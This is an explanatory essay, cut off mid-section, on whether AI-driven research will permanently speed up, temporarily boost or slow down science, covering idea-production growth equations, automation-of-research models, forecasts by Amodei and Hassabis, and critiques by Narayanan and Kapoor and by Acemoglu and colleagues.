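# Will AI-driven research speed up or slow down science in the long run? The arguments and the history of trial-and-error and theory-led discovery

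## What counts as scientific progress, and two ways of making discoveries

Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, prove theorems, review the literature and choose experiments. Economists, philosophers of science and the people who build the systems disagree about whether this will speed up science over the coming decades, and whether any increase will last. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) compares two forecasts from 2024. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (what an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The forecasts differ in subject as well as size, because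 Acemoglu excluded changes to the process of science, which he thought unlikely to be large within the decade.

Faster tools do not settle whether AI will speed up science in the long run. Computers, lasers, DNA sequencers and the internet automated much of what scientists once did by hand. Yet the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that economic growth in the United States did not rise. Jones adds that nobody knows what growth would have been without these tools, and that perhaps it would have fallen.

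AI in research means several kinds of tool. Specialised prediction models learn one task from data. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, learned to predict a protein's folded shape from its chain of amino acids. Language-model assistants answer questions, write code and summarise papers. Autonomous agents work towards a goal through many steps, choosing their own searches and calculations. Automated laboratories connect such software to robots that mix, heat and measure samples, so that the result of one experiment can determine the next.

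### Progress and output

Scientific progress is growth in what researchers, with their tools, can explain, predict or do. Research output is the countable products of research, such as papers, patents, candidate molecules and proofs. Output is much easier to measure than progress, which makes it a tempting proxy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) rejects publication counts as a substitute for measuring progress, because publications contribute different amounts to knowledge and a count ignores their content. Citations show that a paper influenced its field, but the field may have moved in the wrong direction. The only way to find out whether a paper adds anything is to compare its content with what was already known in the field. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher suggested that the number of important publications is the square root of the total. The encyclopedia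 treats this as only an alleged regularity, but if it held, a field that grew a hundredfold, from 10,000 papers to a million, would have only ten times as many important papers, going from 100 to 1,000.

Philosophers also disagree about what progress consists of. Some hold that theories progress by coming closer to the truth. Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan measured progress by the problems that theories solve. Alexander Bird objects that this would give credit for false solutions drawn from false theories, such as the fourteenth-century belief that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. He measures progress by knowledge instead. Heather Douglas defines it as a growing capacity to predict, control and intervene, which according to the encyclopedia comes close to turning scientific progress into technological progress. Dellsén (2021) argues in *Understanding scientific progress* that science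 progresses on a topic when public results make it possible for anyone to understand that topic better.

An AI system that predicts accurately but explains nothing counts as progress under Douglas's definition. Under Dellsén's, it could at most *promote* progress, his term for a change that counts as an improvement only because of what it leads to later. A definition that includes explaining, predicting and doing avoids settling this dispute through word choice, and leaves open the factual question of whether science can keep advancing through prediction without explanation.

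### Explanation, prediction and understanding

An explanation is an account of why something happens that also holds in cases unlike those that first suggested it. Newton's law of gravitation is an example. Two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The law contains only one number that has to be measured by experiment, the gravitational constant. As *A new kind of science*, an article in *Frontiers in Physics*, observes, that number is the same for apples, billiard balls and the moon, provided that gravity is weak and quantum effects play no part.

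Prediction is possible without any of this. A harbour master who has logged the tides for thirty years can forecast tomorrow's high water very well, but has little basis for forecasting it in a harbour a hundred miles away.

Explanation and prediction do not always go together in statistical practice, although philosophers long treated them as two uses of the same reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, modern debate about explanation begins with an account whose most influential statement came from Carl Hempel. In that account, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances, and the same deduction made beforehand is a prediction. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2011) found that researchers in many disciplines used statistical models almost entirely for causal explanation and assumed that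 a model that explains well must predict well. Shmueli argues that the two goals call for different choices at every step of building a model. With machine learning, researchers may make the opposite mistake and assume that a model that predicts well must contain an explanation.

Understanding is the ability of a person or a system to apply an explanation, extend it and see where it fails. On Dellsén's more exact definition, someone understands a phenomenon to the degree that they grasp an accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what. His example is an object attached to a spring. When released, the object accelerates at −kx/m, where k is the stiffness of the spring, m is the mass of the object and x is the distance it was pulled from rest. A person who grasps this knows that a heavier object will accelerate more slowly and that its volume makes no difference. They can extend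 the model by asking how the stiffness depends on the spring's material and number of coils. They can also see that the model breaks down on a tabletop, because the formula leaves out friction. A list of measured accelerations would give correct answers for the springs on the list, but it would not provide this understanding.

### Search and design

Researchers can find something that works in two ways. Empirical search means trying many options and keeping the best, without needing to know why it works. First-principles design means using general laws to work out a design, or the limits on it, before building anything.

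A 60-kilogram adult and a 20-kilogram child want to balance on a seesaw, with the child sitting 1.5 metres from the pivot. The adult can search for the right spot by shuffling along the plank until it levels. Or the adult can use the law of the lever, which requires weight times distance to be equal on both sides, and sit half a metre from the pivot. Searching needs no theory, but the adult must start again whenever a different child gets on, while the law covers every pair of riders. The adult can also tell from the law that sitting a full metre from the pivot will never balance the child where she is. But this simple form of the law assumes an even plank and riders who sit still, so it makes sense to calculate the position first and then adjust it slightly by trial and error.

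Most real research mixes the two in much the same way, and AlphaFold is a case in point. In his 1972 Nobel lecture the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's sequence of amino acids fully determines its shape. As Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, recounts, nobody could exploit this by brute force, because a typical protein has an astronomical number of possible configurations, and simulating the folding from physical principles took too much computing. AlphaFold learned the regularities from data instead. So theory gave researchers reason to think the problem had an answer, decades of laboratory measurement supplied the examples, and a learned model took over the step that first-principles calculation could not manage at a bearable cost. (Manyika heads research at Google, AlphaFold's owner, though he also grants that the stream of announced AI advances has included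 overstatement, false claims and outright failures.)

Agrawal and colleagues think much of science works this way. They describe it as a search through vast numbers of possible questions, ideas, designs and tests, in which AI helps pick out the promising ones and human judgment stays important where data are sparse. Others hope for a larger change. According to Manyika, the computer scientist Stuart Russell believes AI can take science beyond "Edisonian" trial and error and make fields such as biology predictive. How long any acceleration could last depends partly on whether AI only makes search easier or also supplies the theory that search lacks.

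### An equation for the growth of knowledge

Economists who study long-run growth have a compact way to state what "speeding up" would mean. In the form that Jones and others use, with small differences of notation, new knowledge arrives at the rate

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge and dA/dt is the rate at which research adds to it. S is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, human or artificial. The constant θ (theta) sets how much a given effort yields. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery at a given moment, and if it is below 1, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly repeat each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Past discoveries make researchers more productive if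 φ is positive, but make each new discovery harder if φ is negative, because the easier ones have already been made.

To get the growth rate of knowledge, g, divide both sides by A:

g = θ · S^λ · A^(φ−1)

Suppose that φ is less than 1. Then A^(φ−1) shrinks as knowledge accumulates, and growth can hold steady only if effort rises fast enough to make up for it. If effort grows at the rate n, then S^λ grows at λn. If knowledge grows at g, the drag on the right-hand side increases at (1−φ)g. The two cancel when λn = (1−φ)g, which gives the long-run growth rate:

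g = λn / (1−φ)

Neither θ nor the size of S appears in this result. How fast knowledge grows in the long run depends on how fast research effort is growing, so a one-time increase in the number or productivity of researchers does not change the long-run rate.

Jones finds that US data since the 1930s roughly fit λ = 1 and φ = −2. The data measure total factor productivity, an imperfect stand-in for scientific knowledge because it also depends on how well an economy allocates its resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives 4.3% as the average yearly growth of research effort between 1930 and 2015, and rounds it to 4%. With these values, knowledge grows at 4% divided by 3, or about 1.3% a year.

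Now let AI multiply research effort by ten, once, after which effort goes back to growing at 4%. The growth of knowledge jumps tenfold on the first day. But the faster knowledge accumulates, the harder the next discovery becomes, and growth sinks back towards 1.3%. In the end knowledge stands at 2.15 times what it would otherwise have been, 2.15 being the cube root of ten. Jones's solution for the years in between yields this path:

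| Years after the tenfold rise | Yearly growth of knowledge | Knowledge compared with no rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 1.00 times |
| 10 | 3.4% | 1.58 times |
| 25 | 2.0% | 1.88 times |
| 50 | 1.5% | 2.06 times |
| Long run | 1.3% | 2.15 times |

A tenfold rise in θ, which would mean that every researcher became ten times as productive, produces exactly the same table.

The outcome is different if AI changes how fast research effort grows. If effort keeps growing by 30% a year, doubling roughly every two and a half years, knowledge grows by 10% a year. It then doubles in about seven years, compared with more than fifty at 1.3% growth. But if effort levels off, even at an enormous size, the growth rate of knowledge gradually falls towards zero.

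### Level effects, growth effects and bursts

The example shows that "AI will speed up science" can mean two different things. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, drew the same distinction for whole economies. A level effect is a one-time gain that leaves knowledge permanently higher, after which its growth rate returns to the old value. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. In the example, the tenfold jump in effort is a level effect, and sustained growth of 30% a year is a growth effect.

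A level effect can be large. In the example, it equals about 58 years of progress at the old rate. It can also be mistaken for a growth effect for a long time, because level effects may take years to play out, as Lucas noted. Ten years after the jump in the table, knowledge is still growing at more than twice its old rate, and someone looking only at that decade could easily conclude that science had permanently sped up. A decade of fast progress in AI-assisted research would therefore be weak evidence about the long run.

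The value of φ matters as much as anything AI does. Agrawal and colleagues build their model on the special case where λ and φ both equal 1. The drag then disappears, g equals θ times S, and a single tenfold rise in effort permanently makes knowledge grow ten times as fast. That case doesn't fit the historical data for the economy as a whole, because research effort has climbed for decades while growth has not. But φ seems to differ between fields. Jones's estimate for computer chips is about 0.8, and with that value the same 4% growth in effort would support 20% growth in the technology.

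How much AI speeds up science also depends on how fast science would advance without it. Human research effort cannot outgrow the human population forever, and fertility in high-income countries as a group is already too low to keep their populations from shrinking in the long run. Jones shows that if the number of researchers shrinks, knowledge approaches a fixed ceiling. If AI raised the level of knowledge without permanently raising its growth rate, the gain would look modest compared with steady growth of 1.3%, but much more valuable if growth would otherwise fall to zero.

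The equation has no upper limit on A, so discoveries get harder to make but never run out. Jones also considers a world with a best possible idea, where the stock of discoveries is finite. A burst of faster research then only uses up the discoveries sooner, and growth afterwards falls below the old rate.

AI could also lower the long-run rate while raising production in the short run. In one model, from *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), automation raises output immediately but slows later growth if it takes over the tasks novices learn from.

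People hold three positions on these possibilities. Some expect science to speed up permanently. They argue that AI research effort can keep growing far faster than any human workforce, and that AI will find explanations as well as patterns. Others expect science to slow down, arguing that easy prediction and abundant output will displace the theory, training and variety of ideas that later discoveries depend on. A third group expects a temporary burst. They think the gains will be real and perhaps very large, but will fade once the slowest step in research, or the supply of discoveries within reach, limits progress.

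## The case that AI will speed up science for good

The best-known version of the optimistic view is Amodei's forecast for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects biology and medicine to advance at roughly ten times their normal pace for 5 to 10 years, starting only once there is "powerful AI", which he describes as a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Besides analysing data, this AI would act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement.

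Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are tools. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a way of editing genes. He thinks more talent would produce such tools at least ten times as often. A small number of people make them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. And since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams could pursue them at once. This evidence is suggestive, but it relies on hindsight. We can't infer how many similar tools remain to be found from the fact that CRISPR could have come sooner. Amodei believes there are hundreds, but he presents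 his predictions as educated guesses.

Amodei also explains why he expects a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. Cells grow at their own pace, animal experiments take months, and studies in people can take decades. Good data are scarce, and living things are so complex that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments need several rounds. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because a fixed delay of a year or so would take up all of a one-year programme but only a small part of a ten-year one. He is less worried about clinical trials than many people are, because he thinks much of their slowness comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months.

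This forecast alone does not imply that science will speed up for good. A century of progress in ten years, followed by a return to the old pace, would be a very large level effect. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will matter less than readers may think, because other constraints will increasingly limit what extra intelligence can achieve. He also expects AI to find ways around some of those constraints over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with laboratory tests on cells.

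*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes a more gradual change. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. For the next decade or so, he expects people to supply the hypotheses and AI to make their work perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. After that, AI systems may become more like collaborators. He looks for "root node" problems, such as protein folding, whose solutions open up new branches of research. He also hopes to simulate a living cell well enough that biologists could explore on a computer and use the laboratory only to check results.

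Both men run companies that benefit from optimism about AI. Agrawal and colleagues consider it reasonable to discount such forecasts because they help the companies raise money. But the argument for lasting acceleration doesn't depend on either man's authority, and economists have worked it out in some detail.

### The argument and its premises

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The amount of research effort limits how fast science advances.
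2. AI can supply research effort, in amounts that grow with computing power.
3. Advances in knowledge lead to more and better AI, through faster chips, better algorithms and a richer economy that can buy more computers.
4. So research effort keeps growing much faster than the human workforce could, and knowledge grows faster for good.

In the growth equation, the long-run growth of knowledge depends on how fast research effort grows. Human effort grows slowly because it takes more than twenty years to raise and train a scientist, but a trained AI model can be copied onto as many computers as its owner can afford.

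If biology followed the economy-wide estimates, with λ = 1 and φ = −2, making it advance ten times as fast would take ten times the research effort at the start. Keeping up that pace for ten years would take more than 500 times today's effort by the end, because the remaining discoveries would keep getting harder. No human workforce could expand that much, but one made of software might.

If AI only supplied a growing amount of research effort, the acceleration would last as long as people kept paying for more computers. Once better knowledge also produces better AI, the acceleration can sustain itself. It is unclear whether this will happen soon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030: it could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up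 AI research.

### When the feedback explodes

Suppose that research effort rises in proportion to knowledge, so that S = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the growth equation gives

dA/dt = θ · k^λ · A^(λ+φ)

and, after dividing by A, the growth rate

g = θ · k^λ · A^(λ+φ−1)

How the growth rate changes now depends on the exponent λ + φ − 1. If λ + φ is less than 1, the growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates. If the sum is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If it is greater than 1, each advance speeds up the next, and growth accelerates without bound.

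Jones's estimate for computer chips, φ of about 0.8, meets the condition, since the sum is 1.8 when λ = 1. If chip technology began by growing at 20% a year, it would double in 2.7 years, double again in 1.5 years and again in 0.9. In the equation, it would become infinite after a little more than six years, a point economists call a singularity. No real technology becomes infinite, so the result only means that growth would keep accelerating until something missing from the equation stopped it.

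The estimate for the whole US economy falls far short of the condition. With φ = −2, the sum is −1, and growth of 1.3% a year would drop below 0.6% within fifty years. That is worse than today, because research effort that only keeps pace with knowledge grows more slowly than the 4% a year that human research has averaged. For growth to explode with φ = −2, research effort would have to increase more than eightfold each time knowledge doubled.

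A simpler way to apply the test is to compare growth rates. As long as φ is below 1, λ + φ exceeds 1 exactly when a technology's long-run growth is faster than the growth of the research effort behind it. US productivity grew more slowly than research effort, while chip technology grew faster. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) cites estimates that the quality of AI algorithms has also grown faster than the research inputs behind it. Chips and AI algorithms, which determine how much AI research effort the world can have, therefore both appear to meet the condition.

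This helps the optimists, because a field that fails the test alone can still gain from one that passes. Better chips and algorithms would provide more artificial researchers for biology, even if biology did little to improve chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors that help one another in this way. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The paper calls the simulation simple and bases it on recent trends in AI progress, so the six-year estimate is only as reliable as those trends.

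### Automating research one task at a time

AI is unlikely to take over all of research at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (whose estimates of φ appear above), therefore divides research into tasks, such as collecting data, solving equations and running experiments. Machines do some of these tasks and human researchers do the rest. The paper assumes that the tasks complement one another, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. For example, a laboratory with a hundred DNA sequencers still needs somebody to decide what to sequence.

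Suppose AI automates some research tasks and automation then stops. Researchers can concentrate on the remaining tasks and produce more ideas. But if φ, which measures how much existing ideas help produce new ones, is less than 1, this raises the stock of ideas without raising its long-run growth rate.

The outcome changes if automation continues, with machines taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Even a fixed number of researchers then crowd onto fewer and fewer tasks, so the effective effort on each one keeps growing. Long-run growth becomes

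g = (c + n) / (1−φ)

where n is the growth in the number of researchers and c is the yearly gain from concentrating them on fewer tasks. If φ is 0.5, the number of researchers is constant and c is 2%, knowledge grows by 4% a year. Without automation, its growth rate would gradually fall towards zero. This is a true growth effect, and people are still doing some of the research. It does require the stock of machines to grow faster than the effective effort of the researchers. That holds when φ is positive. With φ = −2 the machines themselves become scarce, and the formula no longer applies.

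If machines can do every research task, human numbers drop out entirely:

dA/dt = K · A^φ

K is the stock of machines, which grows as better ideas make the economy more productive. Here growth explodes if φ is greater than zero. This is the same condition as before, because λ is 1 in this model.

Aghion and colleagues also find that growth can explode before automation is complete if plentiful tasks can partly substitute for scarce ones. In one example, machines do half the tasks in both research and ordinary production, and φ is 0.5. Growth then explodes if doubling the stock of ideas would raise output by more than about 41% with the same workers and machines. But the economists think it more natural to assume that tasks are complementary. In that case, a single essential task that only people can do is enough to prevent an explosion, though not necessarily a lasting rise in growth.

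### How prediction shortens a search

The growth models treat research effort as a quantity and include little about what AI does with it. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) gives a more detailed account, using the example of a chemist looking for a small molecule that binds to a particular protein.

A chemist can include or leave out each of N chemical elements or building blocks, which gives 2^N possible combinations. Three blocks give 8 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Testing them all would cost far too much, so the chemist has to decide where to begin, using theory, intuition or an AI model trained on earlier results.

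The model assigns each combination a probability of success, and the chemist tests the combinations in order from most to least promising. She stops when one works, or when the next one's chance of success is too small to justify a test.

Suppose that a working drug is worth $100 million and each test costs $2 million. If a chemist's best candidates each have a 1% chance of working, a test brings in $1 million on average, half its cost, so she never starts. If an AI model can pick out candidates with a 20% chance, a test brings in $20 million on average, and she can expect to succeed after about five tests. Better prediction moves the molecules that work towards the top of the list without changing how many there are. This shortens some searches and makes others worth attempting for the first time.

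A search can also improve later searches. In an extension of the model, the chemist sometimes tests an unlikely candidate because little is known about that region of the search space, and the result will improve later predictions. Automated laboratories build on this by sending every result back to the AI before it selects the next test. Agrawal and colleagues find that faster tests help more when tests are run one after another in this way than when many are run at once, because each result can end the search. They also warn that much of the benefit of AI may be lost without heavy investment in testing capacity.

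Ranking candidates is only one part of research. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something specific to test, and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the four stages to get the productivity of science, so doubling one doubles the total, and a stage that barely works keeps the total low. So far AI has shown the most promise in design, the stage AlphaFold belongs to. The other three still depend heavily on human judgment, which the economists assume will remain hard for AI to match for about ten years. They would call even a doubling of economic growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational, though that is much more modest than a singularity.

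### The burden of knowledge

Discoveries get harder partly because each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add to what earlier generations found. Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. Scientists can respond by training for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by specialising more narrowly, which makes it harder to connect ideas from different fields.

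AI could reduce this burden by helping human scientists keep up. Agrawal and colleagues mention tools that already review the literature or turn papers into podcasts. AI systems could reduce it further by doing the research themselves. Training a model on the literature is expensive, but it only has to happen once because every copy starts with the same knowledge. Trammell notes that copies can also share code and experimental records without years of education. A single system could have equal expertise in immunology, statistics and polymer chemistry, which no person has time to acquire.

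This affects how well the historical estimates of φ apply to AI-driven research. Those estimates come from human researchers, and the burden of knowledge may be part of why they are so low. But discoveries may also get harder because researchers make the easy ones first, which economists call fishing out. Aghion and colleagues observe that AI might solve a problem with the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". How much each contributes is one of the most important unknowns in the argument. If the burden of knowledge explains most of the slowdown, φ could be much higher for AI than for people, and the condition for explosive growth would be easier to meet. If fishing out explains most of it, the old estimates will still apply.

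### Whether this is only brute force

Hassabis argues that brute force could not have produced his company's results, since an average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes. He is answering a common objection that AI merely tries more options, so its progress will slow as the options multiply. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures and then predicted structures for some 200 million proteins. A model that had memorised its examples could not have done this. Hassabis suspects that much of nature can be learned in the same way, because whatever survives for a long time, from a cell to a planet's orbit, has a stable structure with patterns in it.

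So the brute-force objection is wrong about how these systems search, but a narrower version of it is still right. AlphaFold learned from proteins and predicted the structures of other proteins, while an explanation has to hold in cases unlike the ones it came from. Before applying current methods to a problem, Hassabis looks for a huge space of combinations, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding had all three. A young field with little data and no agreed goal has none of them, and theory is most valuable in such fields.

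Learned patterns can also lead people to new hypotheses. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that a defendant's appearance helped predict whether a judge would order detention before trial. They used an algorithm to alter photographs of defendants to make predicted release more likely, and asked people to name what had changed. People noticed that the altered faces looked better groomed and fuller. An unaided researcher would probably have missed the link between fuller faces and release. Once people had put the patterns into words, researchers could test them or look for their causes.

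Optimists also answer that building theories is a research task, so a system able to do all of research could build them too. This is true by definition, so the dispute becomes whether such a system will exist. Hassabis proposes testing this by training an AI on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In early 2026 he said that current systems would clearly fail. He considers asking the right question the hardest part of science, harder than solving a difficult problem that somebody else has posed.

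### The weakest premise

The weakest premise is the first, that the amount of research effort limits how fast science advances. This has been a reasonable assumption for as long as researchers have been scarce. The argument works only if it remains true after AI has multiplied their number hundreds or thousands of times, and no historical data cover that situation.

In the growth equation, λ is a constant, so doubling research effort raises the rate of discovery by the same proportion, however large the effort already is. Trammell finds this implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. There is a limit at any time to how many researchers can do useful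 work in parallel. Better tools raise that limit. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. AI systems that share their knowledge perfectly might raise it a great deal, though copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots.

The outcome depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it keeps up with the supply of artificial researchers, growth explodes as the standard models predict. If it rises more slowly than that supply but still faster than technology as a whole, the explosion comes later. If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automated research could increase the growth rate of knowledge without making growth accelerate forever. That would still be enough for AI to speed up science for good, since the claim requires only a lasting rise in the growth rate.

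Trammell thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion anyway, but he points out that hardly anyone has measured how fast the limit rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents start duplicating one another's work. That experiment would cover research done entirely on computers. In fields that depend on laboratories or patients, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect physical testing to become the scarce resource as the cost of generating ideas approaches zero (*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

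## The case that AI will slow science down

In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extra research effort can harm science. The argument for lasting acceleration treats such effort as useful or, at worst, redundant. Narayanan and Kapoor compare science to a highway with a slow toll booth, where adding lanes makes things worse. The number of papers doubles about every 12 years, but by the available measures, progress appears to have been flat or falling. They call this the production-progress paradox and expect AI to widen the gap.

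They think scientific institutions will adapt in the long run, so they do not predict a permanent slowdown. But they describe several ways AI could damage science before then, and each has to be judged separately.

### More papers, less attention

A scientist can read only so many papers a year. If she reads 200, she covers a tenth of a field that publishes 2,000, but only a hundredth if AI helps the field publish 20,000. The more there is to read, the more she relies on work that is already famous, a pattern Chu and Evans found in their study of citations. Unfamiliar ideas then reach too few readers to catch on, and authors learn that it is safer to stay close to established work.

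Universities hire and promote people partly by counting their papers, so when AI makes papers easier to write, researchers write more of them, whether or not the papers add to knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI could make individual researchers more creative while making their ideas more alike.

But an AI tool that read all 20,000 papers might find the one good idea from an unknown author. Narayanan and Kapoor think that existing search tools such as Google Scholar instead push readers towards papers that are already famous. They also point out that developers don't test how a literature tool would affect a whole field if everyone used it. Still, developers don't have to rank papers by fame. The flood of papers may even weaken the incentive to publish so many. Some AI researchers already put their names to close to 100 papers a year, and once a paper takes almost no work to produce,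 universities may have to stop judging researchers by how many they publish.

### Errors that outrun their correction

Most of the evidence on errors concerns one mistake, data leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) examine in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. Researchers normally train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. Leakage happens when the model has access to information it would not have in real use, so it scores better on the test than it should. In one case, researchers tried to predict which patients had high blood pressure using data that included whether they took drugs for it. In another, the same patients appeared in both the training and test data, although the claim was about new patients.

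The running list *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, draws on 41 publications from 30 fields and covers 648 affected papers. Across the 20 publications that give both the number of papers examined and the number with errors, 560 of 1,014 papers (55%) had errors. Among the larger sets of papers, one in law had the highest share with errors, at 156 of 171.

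Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that had found errors, so their count leaves out fields without such reviews and is not an error rate for all AI-based science. They describe it as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

Leakage can change what a field believes. Political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed papers that made this claim and found leakage in all of them. When they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared.

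Such errors can last for years. A company that ships faulty software hears from its customers, but a scientist who publishes a faulty result often hears nothing. Peer reviewers do not normally check code, and often can't. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data and code, which found that 93% never did. Other researchers then build on the faulty results. In their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a submission to two US senators who wanted to speed up American science, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the government should pay for quality control instead of encouraging still faster adoption of AI.

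The list shows that errors are common, but it doesn't measure whether they spread faster than scientists correct them. It also covers conventional machine learning, mostly from before researchers had AI agents. AI can find errors too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use it to look for flaws in papers. AI therefore makes errors easier both to produce and to catch, and which effect is larger depends on whether anyone has a reason to look for them. At present, researchers gain much more from publishing than from correcting errors. According to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, careful human checking of AI-generated papers has already become a bottleneck that makes publishing slower and more expensive.

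### Wrong theories that predict well

Scientists often abandon a theory after its predictions fail. They look for the cause, and eventually somebody proposes a better theory. A flexible AI model can interrupt this process by learning a correction for each failure. The predictions improve, nobody looks for the cause of the failures, and the wrong theory survives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such corrections to the epicycles that kept Earth-centred astronomy accurate.

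Prediction without explanation causes practical problems as well as theoretical ones. A model may predict which students will drop out without showing why, which leaves a government with little idea of how to keep them in school.

The damage depends on how scientists use the model. If an AI model consistently predicts better than the accepted theory, researchers know that the theory is missing something, and they can look at where the two differ. The study of judges and defendants' faces similarly turned a learned pattern into a hypothesis that people could test. AI would keep a wrong theory in use longer mainly in fields where researchers are satisfied with accurate predictions and get little credit for asking why.

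### Answers without understanding

Scientists earn credit mainly for solving problems. Working on a problem also helps them understand it, and they later use that understanding to teach students, notice mistakes and find new problems. If AI provides the solution, no credit is left to earn, so scientists have less reason to do the work that would have led them to understand the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI in this way to using a forklift at the gym. They cite as a warning the experience of the mathematician William Thurston, who watched people leave a field after he had proved its main theorems.

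Narayanan and Kapoor concede that losing human understanding matters more in some fields than in others. In pure mathematics understanding is the goal, while in weather forecasting people mostly want accurate predictions. AI can also help people understand, for example by explaining a difficult proof, and mathematicians have repeatedly said that they would find such tools more exciting than automatic theorem-provers. But this help depends on people wanting explanations, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that careers in science reward people for seeking them.

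### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a similar idea mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. Their model is about decision-makers, such as doctors and investors, not specifically about scientists.

Each decision requires general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge about a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. The model assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who examines a patient carefully but misunderstands the disease may still choose the wrong treatment.

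People acquire specific and general knowledge through the same effort. A doctor who studies a hard case learns about her patient and also a little about the disease, which adds to what all doctors know. But her own reward comes from treating the patient, and her contribution to medicine benefits other people, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to study.

As a simplified example, suppose a treatment works only if the doctor is right about both the disease and the patient. Medical knowledge about the disease is right 80% of the time. The doctor is right about the patient 60% of the time without studying the case and 80% of the time if she studies it. Studying therefore raises her success rate from 48% to 64%. If she considers the effort worthwhile for any gain above 5 percentage points, she studies.

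Now she gets an AI adviser. With its help, she is right about the patient 90% of the time if she doesn't study and 93% if she does. Her success rate rises to 72% with no effort. Studying would add only 2.4 points, so she stops. She and her patients are both better off.

But if every doctor stops studying, nobody adds to general knowledge, while diseases and treatments keep changing. Suppose medical knowledge about the disease is eventually right only 20% of the time. The success rate is then 18%, even with an excellent adviser. Taking the adviser away wouldn't get doctors studying again, because studying would raise success only from 12% to 16%, which isn't worth 5 points of effort. Acemoglu and colleagues call the end point knowledge collapse, in which general knowledge disappears completely.

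In the full model, people can choose any amount of effort. The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of what people know, meaning the inverse of the variance of their estimate. It changes from one period to the next according to

1/X_next = 1/(X + bE) + Σ²

where E is the total effort people make, b is how much general knowledge each unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Effort adds to the stock, and change makes part of it out of date.

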